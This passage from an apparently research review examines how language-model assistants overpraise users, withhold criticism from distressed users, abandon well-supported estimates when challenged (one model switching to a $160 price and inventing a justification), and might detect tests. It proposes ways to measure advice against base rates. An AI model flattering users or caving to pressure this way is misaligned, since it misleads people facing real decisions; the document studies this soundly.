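The rate of overpraise varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 1.3% of answers to economics questions but 41.9% of moral arguments, and GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of moral arguments. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test business plans. A plan has no answer key, so it is probably more like a moral argument than an exam question, and founders who ask "What do you think?" may get a lot of unearned praise.

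GPT-5.4's praise was somewhat informative. Contributions that deserved the most praise received about four times as much as those that deserved the least, but the researchers estimated that they deserved about 200 times as much. A founder with a poor plan could therefore receive compliments similar to those for an excellent one. How much praise someone deserves is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' judgments.

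Sympathy can also keep a model from criticizing the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first evaluated the narrator's actions, then replied to the same post as though the user had written it. When a model judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgment from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 28% of the time, GPT-5 41% and Llama 3.3 70B 46%. Changes in the other direction were rare.

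Part of this gap may exist because nobody asked the models to evaluate the user. The researchers explicitly requested an evaluation of the narrator but sent the user's version without any instruction. The missing instruction doesn't explain the effect of the user's mood, which the researchers measured by adding one piece of information to the user's version. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 13 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10 points, and even joy raised it by 8.

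Li and colleagues also used posts that state unpopular opinions. When the user was sad or distressed, the models often stopped taking a position but seldom switched from disagreement to full agreement. A founder who writes "I'm miserable at work and I want to start a company" might similarly get sympathy but no assessment of the company.

### When the user's opinion should count

A founder who writes "I'm sure this will work" may have information about the product or the customers that the assistant lacks. Their confidence could therefore be evidence, so an assistant that gives a more optimistic answer after reading it isn't necessarily flattering them.

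In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking models for each probability under three conditions. The prompt contained no opinion, a named stranger's opinion ("Emma believes...") or the user's own ("I believe..."). If the stranger's and the user's views are equally informative, they should move the estimate by the same amount, and any extra movement toward the user's view is sycophancy. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

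The researchers report the average shifts in log-odds. The table converts some of these into the effect on an estimate that starts at 50%.

| Model | No opinion | A stranger believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 48% | 63% |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened no matter who held the opinion, while Llama's shift happened only when the opinion was the user's. Comparing only the first and last columns would have made the two models look similarly sycophantic.

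Founders know more about their own companies than a stranger like Emma does, so a fairer test for startups would compare "the founder is sure this will work" with "I'm sure this will work". A model that passed might still give the founder's confidence too much weight. In Cooper and colleagues' survey of new business owners, poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones, which suggests that a founder's confidence should hardly change the estimate.

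Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy sometimes brought a model closer to the answer Bayes' rule gives. This happened when the model had responded too weakly to the evidence and the user's opinion pushed it further in the right direction. An assistant that is too pessimistic about a treatment could likewise become more accurate by luck if it agreed with a hopeful patient.

### Giving way when challenged

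The founder might also reply to the 80% figure with "Are you sure?" Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, tested this kind of pressure on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model was given a brief listing costs, profit targets and competitors' prices, and recommended a launch price for a premium T-shirt. Claude typically recommended $65, and GPT-5.4-mini $58.

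The researchers then asked whether the model was sure and added that someone, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a different price. If the model didn't adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more forcefully each time. The table shows how often the models switched to exactly the suggested price. Where a row lists two prices, Claude received the first and GPT-5.4-mini the second.

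| Suggested price | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT-5.4-mini, after one challenge | GPT-5.4-mini, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 or $26 | 84% | 99% | 0% | 4% |
| $78 or $70 | 98% | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 or $90 | 64% | 99% | 1% | 11% |
| $160 | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No single launch price is correct, so moving from $65 to $78 may do little harm. A price of $160 is much harder to defend, because the brief listed comparable shirts at $40 to $95. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48. After hearing that an intern preferred $160, it switched to that price and wrote a new justification, now calling the shirt a luxury product.

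Every challenge combined "Are you sure?" with a rival price and its source, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the question, to which Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute such reversals. But there are two reasons to think that Claude wasn't just weighing new information. When the first message suggested $100, before Claude had answered, Claude adopted that price only 0.1% of the time. And after a challenge, Claude changed its answer about as readily for the intern as for McKinsey, although the consultants' opinion should have counted for more.

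GPT-5.4-mini changed its price less than Claude did after recommending one, but a suggestion in the first message moved it more. A suggestion of $90 raised its average recommendation by about $18, while a suggestion of $100 raised Claude's by about $5. A founder who says "My friend thinks I have a 70% chance" might therefore influence GPT-5.4-mini more than Claude if they say it in the first message, but Claude more if they say it after the model has answered.

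Both models are their companies' smaller versions, and the researchers didn't test probabilities. If the pattern did carry over to larger models and to probabilities, a founder who objected once could get a well-supported estimate of 80% replaced with a friend's guess of 30%, along with a fluent explanation of why 30% was right.

### Weak backing for both options

OptimismBench includes a small test of recommendations, with seven models and ten situations. A model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, then separately rates the alternative. Cho and Koshiyama combine the two ratings with the Skew formula. Six models had negative scores, ranging from −13 for GLM-4.5-Air to −70 for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5.4 at −37. Mistral Large scored +5.5. The paper describes the negative scores as caution.

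A negative score means only that the two ratings add up to less than 100. Llama's average total was about 30. It could have given 15 to each option, or 30 to launching a product and 0 to waiting, which would not be cautious. Low ratings for both options can also make sense, because the two options aren't always the only ones. In one situation, a council can approve a plan for bike lanes as it stands or postpone it for further study, and somebody who wants to amend the plan could reasonably reject both.

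The benchmark's salience test measures how much significance a model assigns to the opportunities and risks in a situation. All seven models scored between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this to mean that the models give opportunities more weight than risks. But a positive score could also come from high ratings for both, since a startup can offer a large opportunity and carry a large risk. The paper also describes the method in two incompatible ways, as ratings out of 100 and as a list of the three most important factors.

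### What users do with the advice

Errors in advice matter more if people follow it, and there is some evidence that they do. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies research on human behavior to policy. BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of imaginary decisions designed to trigger common biases. Some had no help, some could use a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had to consult it before answering. A fourth group had to consult a version that prompted them to reflect instead of giving answers.

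One of the decisions tested whether people would stick to a base rate. Participants imagined being a taxi driver choosing between two routes to the airport. A reliable app reported that 15% of drivers arrive late on one route and 11% on the other. They took the better route. Half then learned that the passenger had caught the flight, and half that the passenger had missed it. Without AI, a missed flight made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time. Among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 10 points.

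The same chatbot also made people less likely to stay with a poor choice just because they had already paid for it, and less influenced by a random number when estimating how many babies are born in the US each day. But it made another bias worse. When a magazine offered a poor option that made an expensive subscription look like a bargain, people who had to consult the chatbot were more affected by the poor option than people without AI. The chatbot could identify the trick and still recommend the expensive subscription.

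The chatbot's advice could move people toward a better or worse decision. BIT found no significant effect on similar choices that participants later made without AI. The results may also be skewed because 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice.

Confident wording may make bad advice more influential. Cho and Koshiyama cite Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), who found that people rely too much on overconfident models in several languages. Atwell and colleagues mention earlier research in which seeing a model's stated confidence made users rely less on explanations that supported their own wrong suggestions. An assistant that tells the founder how uncertain its 80% estimate is could therefore help them judge how far to trust that estimate. None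 of these studies followed people deciding whether to leave a real job, so the effect on actual founders is unknown.

### The case for encouragement

A plan that will probably fail can still be worth trying. If a founder would gain G from success and lose L from failure, the attempt pays off on average when the chance of success, p, is high enough that pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives

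p > L / (G + L).

Suppose failure would cost the founder $100,000 in savings and lost salary, and success would bring $1 million. Starting the company then pays off on average if the chance of success is above 9%. With a 20% chance, it is a good bet even though four out of five such founders fail. If success would bring only $150,000, the chance would have to be above 40%, so starting the company with a 20% chance would be a bad bet.

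An assistant that told both founders they had a 70% chance of success would lead only the second into a bad bet. The first still needs the true figure, because a founder who expects to succeed may remortgage a house or turn down an employer's offer to hold their old job. The formula also leaves out how much a loss would hurt. A founder with a year of savings may be unable to afford a bet that would pay off on average.

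Encouragement might also improve the founder's odds. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarize psychological research that links praise for effort to greater persistence, but excessive praise to less resilience after failure. Encouragement that raised the founder's chance of success from 20% to 25% would be valuable, though a forecast of 70% would still be wrong. Persistence also costs money when it keeps someone funding a company that should close.

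Other people benefit from startups even though they usually fail, because customers and employees share in the few large successes. A society might therefore want more people to start companies than would if they judged the odds accurately. It could encourage them by reducing the cost of failure, for example with grants or unemployment insurance, without misleading founders about their risk.

Finally, some users don't want to hear the odds. Ariel and Laban included 35 messages from distressed people who needed sympathy, and counted a reply as a failure if it gave practical advice they hadn't requested. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 6% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 23% and Mistral 7B 42%. Volunteering a failure rate could be a similar mistake. A founder who quit last month and wants help with a pricing page doesn't need to be reminded that most startups close, and a patient may prefer not to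 know the usual survival time for their cancer. But someone who still has a job and asks whether to quit and start a company can use the failure rate to decide.

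## How to test advice against actuarial base rates

An actuarial base rate is a failure rate calculated from complete records of a group, like the death rates that insurers use to price life insurance. To test advice against one, a researcher would send realistic questions to an assistant, work out what chance of failure each reply conveys, and compare it with how often people who made the same attempt failed. None of the studies described so far did all of this, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

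### Choosing the cases and defining failure

The researcher first needs a cohort, a full list of people or companies that began an attempt at about the same time, with a record of what happened to each. For the founder, this could be a list of every software company that registered in Ohio in 2015, showing which were still operating in 2020. Population registers are another good source because they leave out almost nobody. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used surveys and registers of the full Dutch population to predict who would have a child within three years.

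The records have to be nearly complete. Suppose 450 of 1,000 companies have closed, 450 are still operating and 100 have dropped out of the records. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, so nobody could tell whether an assistant's estimate of 50% is right, too low or too high.

The researcher should define failure and choose the period before collecting any replies. The invented companies in the first section had a failure rate of 35%, 80% or 99% depending on the definition, so a researcher who chose the definition after seeing the replies could make the same advice look hopeful or gloomy. Xu and colleagues also require a forecast to use only information available before the decision. A question about a company founded in 2015 can mention the founder's savings that year, but not money the company raised in 2017.

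### Writing the questions

A test message needs enough detail to match it to a failure rate, as in "I'm about to leave my job and open a software company in Ohio with one employee. Should I do it?" "Should I start a company?" is too broad because no single failure rate applies to it. Ideally, the details come from a real company in the cohort, so that the researcher also knows how that company turned out.

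Leaving out the country can change the advice a lot. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model recommended the emergency room in 20% of replies to questions in Chinese. Adding one sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised this to 97%. In English, the rate rose only from 30% to 40%, which was not significant, perhaps because the model already assumed that English speakers were in the United States.

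The researcher should put each case to the assistant in two separate conversations, one asking only for advice and the other also asking for the percentage chance that the company will close within five years. This prevents the request for a number from changing the advice in the first conversation, and lets the researcher check whether that advice is more hopeful than the assistant's estimate. Half of the requests for a number should instead ask for the chance that the company will stay open, because a model with a positive Skew gives too much weight to whichever outcome the question names.

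### Working out what the advice implies

Advice without a number is harder to score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a standard called linguistic calibration, which a text meets if its readers can use it to make calibrated predictions. The researcher could show each reply to several people and ask how likely it suggests the business is to close within five years. The researcher could then show a second group only the founder's question and ask them to guess the same probability. If both groups average 60%, the reply probably gave its readers no information about the risk.

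Readers will disagree about what vague replies mean, and the researcher should record how much. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents worded confidence as a range of probabilities that different readers might perceive, rather than as one number. If half of the readers take "risky" to mean a 30% chance of failure and half take it to mean 90%, the average of 60% doesn't match any reader's interpretation.

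An AI grader could read thousands of replies cheaply, but it may interpret words such as "possible" differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into percentages. Apart from fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance", the models gave higher numbers than people had in earlier studies. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. A grader would therefore score "It's possible that your company will close" as more pessimistic than it sounds to a person, and "It's possible that you'll succeed" as more optimistic.

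Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier research in which models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when they treated the statement it described as true. A grader that assigns startups a high failure rate might therefore score a warning about a startup as stronger than the same warning about an operation. The researcher could reduce this problem by replacing the subject with "the event" before grading.

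If the researcher hand-checks some of the replies, a formula can correct the grader's errors. Suppose 20% of replies make it clear that the company will probably fail. A grader that recognizes 90% of these, but also wrongly counts 30% of the other replies, will report 0.9 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 42%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true share with a formula equivalent to

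true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Here the corrected figure is (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 20%. The hand-checked sample has to be large because the researcher must estimate both error rates from it. Even with 100 hand-checked replies that give a clear warning and 100 that don't, this method would leave the corrected figure uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

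Such corrections can also mislead when a grader makes different errors on different models' replies, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). A researcher comparing several assistants should therefore check replies from each one by hand.

### OpenEstimate

The numbers that assistants give on request are easier to score, and an existing benchmark already scores similar estimates. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested how well models estimate 178 statistics that probably nobody has published. They calculated 43 on salaries from Glassdoor's job listings, 61 on companies from the PitchBook database, and 74 on health from NHANES, a US survey that includes medical examinations.

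Only 19 of the statistics describe everyone in a dataset. Each of the other 159 describes a subgroup that meets one, two or three randomly chosen conditions, such as non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. A model may have memorized the average weight of American adults, but its training data is much less likely to include the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level, so the model has to infer that figure from related facts. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may still have been in the training data.

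The models answered with probability distributions, which give a best estimate and its uncertainty. The researchers compared each best estimate with an estimate based on a few records drawn at random from the same subgroup. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth.

| Data | Against 5 records | Against 10 | Against 20 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
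| Salaries (Glassdoor) | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Companies (PitchBook) | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health (NHANES) | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

The company results barely change with the number of records, probably because a few companies with enormous funding dominate the averages, so even 30 random companies give a poor estimate. Across all the models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, the researchers found a model's estimate to be as useful as about five records, though some models did much worse. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

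If the true failure rate is 80%, an estimate based on five random companies would be off by about 13 percentage points on average. A founder could learn from a model with that accuracy that failure is likely, but not whether the chance is 70% or 90%. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of consumer choices. A language model's initial assumptions were as informative as a survey of at most about 40 people by one measure and, on all but one dataset, at most about 6 by another.

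OpenEstimate can't show whether advice is too hopeful, because it mostly tests estimates of averages instead of failure rates. A model could accurately estimate how much money a typical company raises but not how many companies close. The models tended to estimate too high, which is optimistic for a salary but pessimistic for cholesterol.

The benchmark also leaves out irrelevant details, because Renda and colleagues kept a condition only if it changed the statistic by at least 5%. A test of advice needs some, such as a founder's enthusiasm, to check whether they wrongly change the model's estimate.

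*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked for many percentages as well as averages. On the NHANES questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median answer was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%. These underestimates would be optimistic if every question were about an illness, but some were about habits, such as whether people had ever smoked 100 cigarettes. The models also gave ranges meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, but only 9–44% of them did.

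Researchers should also count the questions a model fails to answer. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions when it had little time to reason, and its median error on the rest was only 6% of the true value. When it had enough time to answer every question, its median error was 24%, probably because it had answered only the easier questions before.

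### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the signed error described earlier. If an assistant tells founders they have a 60% chance of failing when 80% of them fail, its error is −20 percentage points, so its estimate is too optimistic.

Percentage points can hide serious errors when failure is very rare or very common. If an operation has a 5% risk of death and the assistant says 1%, the error is only −4 points, though the true risk is five times as high. The researcher should therefore also calculate the error in log-odds, which is

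ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)),

where q is the stated failure rate and p the actual one. For the founders, this gives 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. For the operation it gives −1.65, a larger error. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the researcher should use the average answer for a group or cap individual answers at, say, 1% and 99%.

Both scores can be applied to forecasts by recent AI agents. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built statistical models to predict stock returns and estimated the chance that each model would beat the historical average. The table covers the cases where an agent reached a positive conclusion, which nearly always meant it put this chance at 50% or more. Results are shown as chances of failure.

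| Agent | Stated failure rate | Actual failure rate | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 41% | 59% | −18 | −0.73 |
| Sol | 31% | 52% | −21 | −0.88 |
| Terra | 34% | 65% | −31 | −1.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 92% | −46 | −2.60 |

All four agents were too optimistic. The analysis left out their negative conclusions, but that doesn't explain the optimism, because a calibrated agent's 60% forecasts should come true 60% of the time whether or not its lower forecasts are included. The stated probabilities also did little to distinguish the statistical models that worked from those that didn't. Adding them to predictions based on the agents' conclusions improved the Brier score by at most 0.005.

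Medical statisticians have used signed measures for years. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. ADNEX ranked 894 women by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its estimates implied. Its average estimate was about 39%, while 49% of the women had cancer.

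They also recommend using the calibration slope to check whether estimates are too spread out. A slope below 1 means that a model's estimates are too high for the people at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. In a test of advice, this would suggest that an assistant gives too much weight to each founder's details. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1.

### The constant answer

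Every test should include the constant adviser from the first section, who gives everybody the base rate. The scaled Brier score, which Van Calster and colleagues also describe, compares the assistant with this adviser. It is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's Brier score to the constant adviser's, so it is positive only if the assistant does better.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this comparison can change the conclusion. Models were given two to five facts about an American and asked, for example, how likely that person was to have diabetes. A score of 0 meant doing no better than simple guesses such as always answering 50%, and 100 was essentially perfect. The best model with public weights averaged 33, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the public-weight models on a subset of the questions. But answering with the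 true overall rate for every person would have scored 46 on that subset. With that as the zero point, every model would have scored close to zero.

This is a demanding comparison because the constant adviser is given the true rate, while the models had to estimate it. A researcher could add a second constant adviser that gives every founder the assistant's estimate for founders in general. If that adviser scores better than the assistant's estimates for individual founders, the assistant's adjustments are making its advice worse.

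An assistant is unlikely to predict individual lives very accurately. In the Dutch contest, the researchers simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy, and found that even an ideal forecaster would make mistakes. The best real forecasts were less accurate than that ideal, and advanced methods did no better than classical ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) covers hundreds of life outcomes and reports that machine learning had little advantage over a simple procedure. An assistant that stays close to the base rate may therefore give nearly the best advice available.

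### Why each field needs its own score

Suppose an assistant answers questions from 1,000 people in each of four fields, and estimates the same chance of failure for everyone in a field. All the numbers are invented.

| Attempt | What counts as failure | Stated | Actual | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a company | Closing within ten years | 60% | 80% | −20 | −0.98 |
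| Becoming an actor | No regular acting work after five years | 85% | 95% | −10 | −1.21 |
| Having a routine operation | A serious complication | 25% | 5% | +20 | +1.85 |
| Buying a stock fund | A loss after five years | 30% | 20% | +10 | +0.54 |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.05 |

The assistant is wrong in every field, by 15 points on average, but the average signed error is zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It tells founders and actors that their chances are better than they are, and it overstates the risk of a fairly safe operation, which may lead patients to turn it down.

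Other overall scores are just as misleading. The AUC for all 4,000 people is 0.91 because the assistant assigns higher probabilities to actors failing than to patients having complications. Within each field the AUC is 0.5, so its estimates are no better than chance at ranking founders, for example, by their risk of failure. Its Brier score of 0.13 is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but worse than the 0.10 from giving each field's base rate.

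A researcher should therefore report every score by field. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing medical forecasts, similarly recommends reporting calibration, with confidence intervals, for important subgroups as well as the whole dataset.

All four answers in the table are also too close to 50%, so the assistant may just be hedging, as models may do in medical forecasts. To check this, the researcher would need to test the assistant on common and rare failures from the same field.

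### What can go wrong

An assistant that has memorized a published failure rate gives its users the right figure, so recall is legitimate. But it is weak evidence of how the assistant would answer a founder whose type of company has no published rate. The test should include both published and newly calculated rates, with results for each reported separately.

It is a more serious problem when a model recalls what happened to a particular company or patient, as the audit of cancer trials showed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives such leaks as one of two main reasons to distrust claims about how well models forecast.

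One check is to hide identifying names from the model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had models estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. On one benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was 0.97 when the models knew which agents and tasks they were judging, and −0.22 when they didn't. The drop alone doesn't prove that the models had memorized the results, since an agent's name also suggests how capable it is. Lorenz and Fritz tested for memorization separately.

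It is safest to use outcomes from after the model's training cutoff, but complete records take years to accumulate. A ten-year failure rate is only available for companies that started at least ten years ago. A researcher could use recent companies to test forecasts of closure within a year and older ones to test knowledge of long-term rates.

Long-term rates may also be out of date. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numbers in Norwegian law such as tax rates, compares each answer with every value the number has had. This separates outdated answers from those that were never correct. A researcher with failure rates for each year could do the same to distinguish an assistant that repeats an old rate from one that is optimistic.

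Assistants may also give a rate from the wrong country. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US. In English, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower for Nigeria. If an assistant gives a founder in Lagos the US closure rate, comparing its answer with both countries' rates should reveal the mistake.

The cohort can suffer from survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 people start working on a company, 200 give up before registering it, and 400 of the 800 registered companies close. A business register would show a 50% failure rate, but 600 of the original 1,000 failed. An assistant that correctly tells people who are just starting that 60% fail would look 10 points too pessimistic. The question should match the stage where the records begin, for example by saying that the founder has just registered the company.

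The people who ask for advice may also differ from the cohort. Founders who consult an assistant might be better prepared than most, or have more doubts. Medical risk models show how inaccurate a rate can be when applied to a different group. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested models for COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries. For one model, the ratio of actual to predicted events was 1.32 overall, but the 95% prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.35 to 4.99. It could overstate the risk almost threefold in one setting and understate it fivefold in another.

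Tracking outcomes for the assistant's real users would avoid this mismatch, but the advice affects who starts a business. If the assistant persuades everyone whose business plan is weak to stay in their job, the remaining founders will fail less often than it predicted, and its good advice will look too pessimistic.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple probe on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the probe distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUC above 0.7. This doesn't show that the models answered differently when tested, but an assistant that did might mention failure rates more often in a test than in ordinary use. Using real people's messages as test prompts would make this less likely, and Choukhmane and colleagues' financial survey showed that such messages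 are easy to collect.

### Testing whether missing failures are the cause

The first experiment Lee proposes, comparing models' estimates for clinical trials with the outcomes, could show that models are too optimistic but not why. Comparing fields that document failures well with fields that don't would help, but these fields may also have different failure rates, and a model that always leans toward 50% would then make different errors for that reason alone. To rule this out, the researcher should compare fields that have the same true failure rate but document failures differently.

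A complete cohort lets a researcher measure how often successes and failures are written about. In the earlier formula, s and f are the average number of accounts per success and per failure, and f was hard to estimate because nobody had a list of the failures. A complete cohort includes that list, so the researcher can search a large collection of web text for every company, count the accounts of each, and calculate s/f. The table shows what would happen in three fields where half of all attempts fail.

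| Field | True failure rate | s/f | Share of accounts that describe a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures documented as often as successes | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Successes documented more | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| Failures documented more | 50% | 1/4 | 80% |

A model that copied the record would output the failure rates in the last column, while one that had learned the true rates would output 50% each time. Real models will probably fall in between. Copying the record produces a log-odds error of −ln(s/f) whatever the true failure rate, so the error is −1.39 when s/f is 4. If a model output 40% for that field, its error would be −0.41, about 30% of the error from copying.

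The field with too many accounts of failure helps distinguish the effect of failures missing from the written record from a general habit of encouragement. If post-training made the model encouraging, it should be too hopeful in all three fields. If the written record is responsible, the model should be too pessimistic where failures get more attention, and pretrained models should show the same pattern.

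The fields would also need to be similar in other ways, such as how easy it is to find a published failure rate. One pair of fields could differ for many reasons, so a convincing comparison would need dozens of pairs.

A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence about cause. Researchers could invent several trades, set a failure rate for each, and write thousands of accounts of people who tried them. They could then train copies of a small model on these accounts, leaving out a different share of the failures for each copy. Any consistent difference between the copies' estimates of the failure rates would have to come from the missing accounts. This could show that leaving out failures makes a model optimistic, but not how much it affects a large assistant that was also trained on failure statistics.

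## Training and other corrections

Researchers have tested most corrections on numerical forecasts, which can be scored. Some corrections change a model's instructions or adjust the number it gives, and others retrain the model. Several reduce errors considerably, but there is much less evidence that they would improve an assistant's advice when nobody has asked for a number.

### Warnings and stated rates

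Cho and Koshiyama tried the simplest correction on GPT-5.4. In its instructions, they warned that AI systems are often systematically optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 percentage points, from about 49.5% to 46.0%.

They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10. That would be right if its estimates of success had fallen and its estimates of failure had not. But Skew adds the chances of success and failure, so if both had fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by about 7. The estimates would then be no less optimistic, because the chance of failure would have fallen as much as the chance of success.

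Warning a model about optimism makes sense only if its estimates are too optimistic. GPT-5.6-Sol already underestimated the long-term survival of cancer patients, so such a warning could make those estimates even less accurate.

Supplying the actual rate worked much better, since every model repeated it exactly, but repeating a rate only requires reading it. To advise the founder, an assistant has to decide which companies are comparable, find their closure rate for the right period, and adjust it for details such as an early customer. Models can still make errors in that adjustment. In PHBench, where the prompt stated the overall success rate, three Gemini models' average forecasts ranged from about 0.6 to 1.7 times that rate.

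### Asking for better reasoning

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 alternative prompts. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy. The table shows the effect of three of the added instructions. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

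| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.4 points |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the gain from telling them to think about base rates was small. It wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. The models also had to recall the base rates themselves. In a second experiment, which combined several instructions and added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably helped.

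Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts significantly worse. The forecasts moved further from 50% without becoming more accurate, perhaps because the models overstated the strength of their evidence or counted the same evidence twice.

Models do much better when a problem supplies all the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave such problems to models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and their direct answers were nearly perfect. For example, a test might detect 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 10% of people have the condition, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. The founder's question supplies none of these numbers, so the assistant has to estimate how much more common an early customer is among companies that survive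 than among those that don't.

### Asking more than once

Jhang mainly tested whether a model gives better answers when it lists five weighted estimates in one reply and the researcher averages them. The results were inconsistent. On the problems with stated base rates, listing five estimates increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 percentage point and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's. In another test, models learned that an event had happened and then gave its probability, which should have been 100%. Listing five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 11 points further from 100% and Claude's about 4 points closer.

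A later experiment by Jhang asked models for five estimates, either alone or with a weight for each. Requesting the weights raised the errors on three measures by 2 to 4 points. Weighting the average, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The errors therefore rose because requesting weights changed the estimates the models gave.

Asking the same question in separate conversations and averaging the answers is cleaner, but the benefits also seem limited. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. On questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, this improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.239, but the calibration error rose slightly, from 21.8 to 22.9 percentage points.

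Averaging reduces random variation but not any error that the answers share. If a model's estimates of the founder's chance of failure scatter around 60% and the true failure rate is 80%, the average of a hundred estimates will still be close to 60%.

### Looking up official statistics

An assistant that can search the web can look up a failure rate instead of relying on memory. For a new US business, it could find the official survival tables or one of the many pages that repeat "90% of startups fail". The search helps only if the assistant checks what the source counts as failure, over what period, and in which country.

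None of the studies described here tests whether looking up official statistics improves advice. The closest evidence comes from *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had models forecast events from spring 2026, first from the question alone and then with news articles that another model had found. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the study used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

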